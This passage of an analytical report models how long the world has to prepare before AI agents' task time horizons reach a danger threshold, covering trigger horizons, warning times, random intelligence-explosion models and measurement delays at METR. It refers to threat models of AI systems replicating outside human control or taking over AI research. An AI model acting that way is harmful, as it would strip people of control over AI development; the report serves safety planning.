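The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a setting called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", which controls how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. It plays much the same role as r in the formula above. Kwa points out that there is little data for choosing its value, yet the choice can put the model's date for the first automated coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

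The standard example gives a similar spread. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years of work is 250,000 hours, or 12.6 doublings above 40 hours. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the frontier reaches 125 years in 2029. It gets there in early 2031 if every doubling takes four months, in 2034 if each takes 10% longer than the one before, and in 2041 if each takes 20% longer.

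The AI Futures forecast is sensitive to this parameter because its threshold is far above current horizons. When Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his own threshold to a one-year horizon, he also made his forecast less dependent on the shape of the curve, because a work year is only 5.6 doublings above 40 hours. The frontier reaches that threshold in 18 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, and in 28 months if each is 10% longer.

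### Random progress

Research breakthroughs arrive at unpredictable times, even when the growth curve is known. In an October 2026 paper, Li and colleagues study how this randomness affects the date of an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development until progress becomes extremely fast.

In their model, progress consists of separate ideas. Each idea multiplies AI capability by some factor, and the wait for the next one is random but gets shorter on average as capability rises. If every idea doubles capability, the average time for each doubling is a constant fraction of the time for the one before, as in the speeding-up formula. The researchers illustrate this with a fraction of 0.76 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Capability then reaches infinity after 19 months on average, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 9.7 and 31.9 months.

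Progress is much harder to predict when it comes from a few large ideas than from many small ones. If each idea adds only 1% to capability, the delays and lucky breaks mostly cancel out, and the same range narrows to between 15.5 and 17.9 months.

The researchers prove that the relative uncertainty about the remaining time does not shrink as the explosion approaches. After each idea, the rest of the process is a faster copy of the whole, with every average wait shorter by the same factor. For ideas that double capability, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its average, which is seven months when an average of 19 months remain and a little under two months when an average of five remain.

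This result assumes the forecaster knows the growth parameters exactly. It also concerns the time until capability becomes infinite, not the time until it crosses a particular danger horizon. Uncertainty about the danger horizon would therefore add to the uncertainty from the model's randomness.

Li and colleagues prove that when the growth rate is unknown and might be only barely faster than exponential, the average wait for an explosion can be infinite even if an explosion is certain. In the speeding-up example, the limit rises from 40 months to 400 if each doubling is 1% shorter than the last instead of 10%, and to 4,000 if it is 0.1% shorter. If the reduction could be arbitrarily close to zero, these long waits can make the average infinite. In the researchers' illustration, the median wait is 17.3 months if an explosion happens at all, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than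 five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. A forecaster in this position should give a median and a range instead of an average.

Observers cannot quickly tell from progress which kind of growth is under way. The researchers considered an observer who knows the initial rate and exactly how fast the alternative would accelerate, and who sees every idea arrive. If each idea doubles capability, this observer needs nine ideas to tell accelerating growth from steady growth with a 5% error rate, which takes an average of 17.3 of the 19 months. METR's time horizon series covers more than nine doublings, but forecasters using it don't know the initial rate or how fast the alternative would accelerate, and they have noisy measurements.

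The explosion depends on assumptions that may not hold. Li and colleagues show that capability stays finite at every date if research speed eventually levels off, or if there is any fixed delay before new ideas start helping with research, as there would be if each idea required a training run. With a three-month delay and the illustrative parameters, growth is still faster than exponential, and the number of completed doublings eventually doubles about every six months. A danger horizon of 1,670 hours could therefore still arrive much sooner than it would under steady growth.

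## Working out the warning time

Because forecasts can't fix the crossing date to within a few months, a government or an AI company might prefer to wait for a sign that the danger is close. The sign could be a *trigger horizon*, a time horizon below the danger horizon that people choose in advance as the signal to act. The *warning time* is the number of months between reaching the trigger horizon and reaching the danger horizon. It comes from the crossing-date formula, with the trigger horizon in place of the current one:

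**warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger horizon / trigger horizon)**

If the doubling time is four months, a trigger set at a tenth of the danger horizon gives only 13.3 months' warning. A tenfold error in the danger horizon shifts the predicted date by the same amount.

| Trigger horizon | Hours, if the danger horizon is 167 | Warning, doubling every 4 months | Warning, doubling every 7 months |
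|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 83.5 | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| A quarter | 42 | 8.0 months | 14.0 months |
| A tenth | 16.7 | 13.3 months | 23.3 months |
| A hundredth | 1.67 | 26.6 months | 46.5 months |

In the standard example, the frontier is at 40 hours on 20 November 2026. It has already passed a trigger set at a tenth of the danger horizon, and with a four-month doubling time it reaches a trigger set at a quarter about a week later. A trigger chosen on that date can therefore give at most about eight months' warning, and less if growth accelerates.

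An error in the danger horizon changes the warning time by as much as it changes the crossing date. Suppose a company picks 16.7 hours as its trigger because it believes the danger horizon is 167 hours. If the true danger horizon is 1,670 hours, the company gets 26.6 months' warning instead of 13.3. If the true horizon is 16.7 hours, the company gets no warning.

### Choosing a trigger for a given warning time

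A planner who knows how much time the preparations need can solve the formula for the trigger:

danger horizon / trigger horizon = 2^(warning time / doubling time)

| Warning wanted | Trigger, doubling every 4 months | Trigger, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times below (21 hours) | 3.3 times below (51 hours) |
| 2 years | 64 times below (2.6 hours) | 11 times below (15.5 hours) |
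| 3 years | 512 times below (20 minutes) | 35 times below (4.7 hours) |

The figures in brackets assume a danger horizon of 167 hours. Each extra year of warning divides the trigger by 8 at the faster doubling time, or by 3.3 at the slower one.

The planner must choose a trigger without knowing which doubling time will hold. A 51-hour trigger gives a year's warning if the horizon doubles every seven months, but only 6.9 months if it doubles every four. The 21-hour trigger gives at least a year in both cases, but the planner would act nine months earlier than necessary if the horizon doubles every seven months.

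### The cost of an early trigger

A trigger that gives two or three years' warning has to fire on systems that look harmless. At a four-month doubling time, the two-year trigger is 2.6 hours, just below the horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that METR estimated for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR assessed whether the model could lead to automated AI research or to AI systems replicating outside human control, and concluded that it was a low-risk, incremental improvement. A planner with a two-year trigger would still have had to act on that model, because the trigger marks how far off the danger is.

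The three-year trigger of 20 minutes would have been reached by the end of 2024, when o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. A model at that level can usually complete METR's nine-minute bug fix but fails more often than not on METR's 56-minute data conversion script. It would have been hard to persuade anyone to restrict such a system over what its successors might do in 2027.

Even systems much closer to the assumed danger horizon have obvious weaknesses. In October 2026, according to OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Someone who looked only at those failures, and not at the improvement since March, might conclude that month-long tasks were many years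 off.

An early trigger does little harm if it only prompts someone to write a contingency plan, but it does more if it withdraws agents from use. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. If the danger horizon is 1,670 hours, the two-year trigger fires 37 months before the danger instead of 24, so any restriction lasts 13 months longer than planned.

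### The same error matters more near the crossing

A tenfold error moves the crossing date by a fixed number of months, but the error as a share of the remaining wait grows as the frontier advances:

relative error = log₂ k / doublings remaining

A tenfold error in the danger horizon (k = 10) changes the wait in a ten-year forecast by 11% if the doubling time is four months and by 19% if it is seven. The change is 42% for a forecast that starts from o1, whose horizon is eight doublings below a work month, and 161% in the standard example, where 2.06 doublings remain.

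Once the relative error exceeds 100%, a tenfold overestimate of the danger horizon means that the crossing has already happened. This became possible around the spring of 2026, when the frontier passed 16.7 hours, a tenth of the assumed danger horizon. Before then, a tenfold overestimate would have meant less time to prepare than predicted, but still some.

For example, suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and work starts on 20 November 2026. If the danger horizon is 1,670 hours, the safeguard is ready 9.5 months before the crossing. If the horizon is 167 hours, the safeguard is 3.8 months late, and if the horizon is 16.7 hours, it is 17 months late. If the crossing were ten years away, the builders would finish in time in all three cases and wouldn't need to know which was true.

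### The chance that the crossing has already happened

A forecaster who is unsure whether the danger horizon is 16.7, 167 or 1,670 hours can spread probability over the whole range. The simplest way is to use a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the danger horizon follows a bell curve. Suppose the median is 167 hours and there is a 90% probability that the horizon is within a factor of ten of that. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle, so one standard deviation is 3.32 / 1.645, or 2.02 doublings.

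The chance that the danger horizon is below a frontier horizon of H hours, so that the crossing has happened, is then

chance of crossing = Φ( log₂(H / 167) / 2.02 )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. At 40 hours, log₂(40 / 167) is −2.06, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the middle, and Φ(−1.02) is 15%.

| Frontier horizon | Date, doubling every 4 months | Date, doubling every 7 months | Chance that the crossing has happened |
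|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | November 2026 | November 2026 | 15% |
| 80 hours | March 2027 | June 2027 | 30% |
| 160 hours | July 2027 | January 2028 | 49% |
| 320 hours | November 2027 | August 2028 | 68% |

The chance rises from 15% to 68% over three doublings of the horizon, which take 12 months at the faster rate and 21 at the slower. It rises fastest when the horizon is around 167 hours, by about five percentage points a month if the horizon doubles every four months. For a forecaster with this belief, there is no single date on which the situation changes from safe to dangerous.

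The width of the range matters a good deal. If 90% of the probability lay within a factor of three instead of ten, the chance would be 2% at 40 hours but 83% at 320. A forecaster who is more confident about the danger horizon can therefore wait longer, but then has less time to act. Uncertainty about the current horizon matters much less. If the 95% interval around 40 hours is a factor of two either way, the 15% chance at 40 hours becomes 16%.

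Experience could also change these odds. If we knew that agents with a 40-hour horizon were not dangerous, we could rule out the lowest 15% of the distribution. Its median would rise to about 219 hours, which would make the predicted date 1.6 months later at a four-month doubling time. The chance that the danger horizon is at most 80 hours would fall from 30% to 17%, but the chance that it is at most 320 hours would still be 62%. The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than such knowledge, because an agent can be capable of serious harm for months before anyone uses it that way. The record also already includes several high-profile hacking incidents involving autonomous agents in 2026, according to The Indian Express.

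If the danger horizon is at its median of 167 hours and the doubling time is four months, a trigger at 16.7 hours gives 13.3 months of warning. Under the same distribution, however, there is a 5% chance that the danger horizon is below 16.7 hours and the warning comes too late. To be 95% sure of a full year's warning, a planner needs to set the trigger at the horizon models reach one year before they reach 16.7 hours. That is 2.1 hours with a four-month doubling time and 5.1 hours with a seven-month one. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, passed the lower of these triggers in August 2025.

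### How one release can use up a doubling

The formula treats the frontier as a smooth line, but companies release models one at a time. METR's estimates put GPT-5.2 at about 6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later, at about 12. The horizon therefore doubled in a period when a four-month doubling time predicts only half a doubling. The jump looked slightly larger before METR corrected an error in its curve fitting. Using the earlier figures, akimakimov calculated in *AGI Progress Journal* that the horizon had grown from 394 minutes to 870 in 56 days, or doubled every 49 days.

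A jump of that size can pass the trigger and the danger horizon at once. Suppose the danger horizon had been 14 hours and the trigger 7 hours. On the earlier figures, GPT-5.2 was below the trigger at 6.6 hours, and the next jump put Opus 4.6 above the danger horizon at 14.5 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the formula gives four months' warning, but there would have been none. Jumps don't shorten the warning on average, because the trend already averages over jumps and pauses, but they make a trigger close to the danger horizon unreliable.

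Measurement error makes it hard to know how large the jump was. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the estimate for GPT-5.2 has METR's usual error of a factor of two either way, its range is roughly 3 to 12 hours. The two ranges overlap, so there may have been no jump. At the other extreme, a jump from 3 to 66 hours would be 4.5 doublings, or 18 months of progress at the four-month rate. METR's errors for different models tend to be in the same direction, which makes both extremes unlikely.

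At this level, the choice of a single test task can decide whether a trigger fires. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or 5.3 months of warning at the faster doubling time and 9.3 at the slower. A correction can also reset a trigger after it fires. A 13-hour trigger would have fired when METR published Opus 4.6's horizon on 20 February 2026, and METR's correction on 3 March would have reset it.

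The way researchers estimate how long tasks take humans can also delay the signal. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts makes AI horizons 28 to 47% longer. If that correction is right, and horizons double every four months, frontier models pass any trigger 1.4 to 2.2 months before METR's published figures show it. ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by 4.8 months at the same doubling time.

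### Delays in seeing the trigger

Warning time starts when the frontier passes the trigger, but nobody can act until they know it has passed, so any delay in finding out shortens the usable warning. A trigger at a quarter of the danger horizon gives eight months of warning at a four-month doubling time. If the measurement arrives two months late, six months remain.

A two-month delay in publishing measurements is realistic. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often longer. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and METR added it to its public page on 4 February 2026. METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May. METR never measures some models. When it published the Mythos result, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the recent releases without a measurement.

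Companies also use models internally before releasing them. METR's study of Anthropic covers three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and The Indian Express reports that these models are behind the recent acceleration. The first had finished training at least three months before METR published the study. If the danger could come from inside the company, for example through AI systems that take over AI research, a trigger based on public models fires too late by the full time between a model's first internal use and its release.

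A trigger also has to be a horizon that someone can measure. Lee puts the hardest tasks in METR's earlier suite at about 30 hours of human work, and METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable. A trigger at a tenth of the assumed danger horizon was therefore at the edge of that suite's range, and a trigger at a quarter was beyond it. METR's November update added longer tasks, but adding many more would be expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs to do one. One attempt at a 1,670-hour task would cost more than $80,000 and take ten months of full-time work, during which the frontier horizon would grow almost sixfold at a four-month doubling time.

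Agents might also be able to complete long tasks without a long horizon. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months can be split into pieces that take a few weeks or less. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might assign these pieces to others, and the group could make progress on projects of almost any size. A planner with a trigger at 80 hours and a danger horizon of 1,670 hours expects 17.5 months' warning at a four-month doubling time. If Cotra's argument held completely, most of that warning would disappear. She doubts that it does, because splitting up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months, but she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

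### Forecasts as warning

One could object that the warning is longer than this, because anyone could extend the trend to 167 hours once METR published it in March 2025. In the standard example, the frontier reaches 167 hours in late July 2027. That is 28 months of warning, more than twice what a trigger at a tenth of that horizon gives.

The objection is right that a forecast gives longer notice than an observation does. But people have to trust the forecast before any system has shown the ability, and the 2025 forecast was a poor guide to the timing. METR's central estimate for the one-month horizon was mid-2029, which implied about 51 months' notice. If the standard example is right, the actual notice was nearly two years shorter. A planner who had scheduled a four-year programme of safeguards to fit METR's estimate would be less than halfway through it on 20 November 2026, with only eight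 months of notice left.

Shorter forecasts have missed too. In April 2026, Lee extrapolated from a doubling time of six or seven months and expected models to manage 40-hour tasks some time in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. Benjamin Todd estimates that the frontier was already at or near 40 hours in November 2026. Cotra raised her forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 within weeks of the release of Opus 4.6. Her two forecasts differ by at least two doublings, as much as separates the frontier from the danger horizon in the standard example. The second forecast now looks too high, because a frontier at 40 hours in November would reach only about 50 by the new year at a four-month doubling time.

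In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used a forecast to judge how much time was left. It extended the time horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose little risk if trends held, although it could not rule out significant breaks in the trend. At a four-month doubling time, the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 7.6 hours in six months. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in three months. Actual growth can therefore quickly use up the margin in such a forecast, though this example does not refute METR's conclusion, which concerned OpenAI's models and assumed faster growth than the trend.

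A rule based on a forecast is also a trigger. Suppose the rule is to act when the danger is less than six months away, and the assumed doubling time is four months. This sets the trigger at the danger horizon divided by 2.8 (2^1.5), or 59 hours in the standard example. Assuming a two-month doubling time to be safe lowers the trigger to 21 hours, which the frontier has already passed. The forecast adds no information about the danger horizon, so if the assumed horizon is ten times too high, the rule fails in the same way as any other trigger.

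The forecast can justify acting before the evidence is alarming, if people believe it. Specialists have found such forecasts hard to believe even when they covered only the next few months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. METR published its finding of a twofold speed-up about 13 months after the faster growth began. On Cotra's reading, Anthropic had by then crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

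Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reacted to the same study by saying he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. At a steady four-month doubling time, the frontier time horizon would grow from 40 hours to 67 in three months and to 320 in twelve. If the danger horizon is in that range, a trigger set at a tenth of it should have fired already, and waiting for a clearer demonstration would use up much of the remaining time.

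The time a safeguard takes to build determines what kind of warning it can rely on. A six-month safeguard can wait until the frontier time horizon reaches 59 hours, which happens in late January 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months. The trigger for a two-year safeguard was 2.6 hours, and the only argument for starting one in November 2025 was an extrapolated trend.
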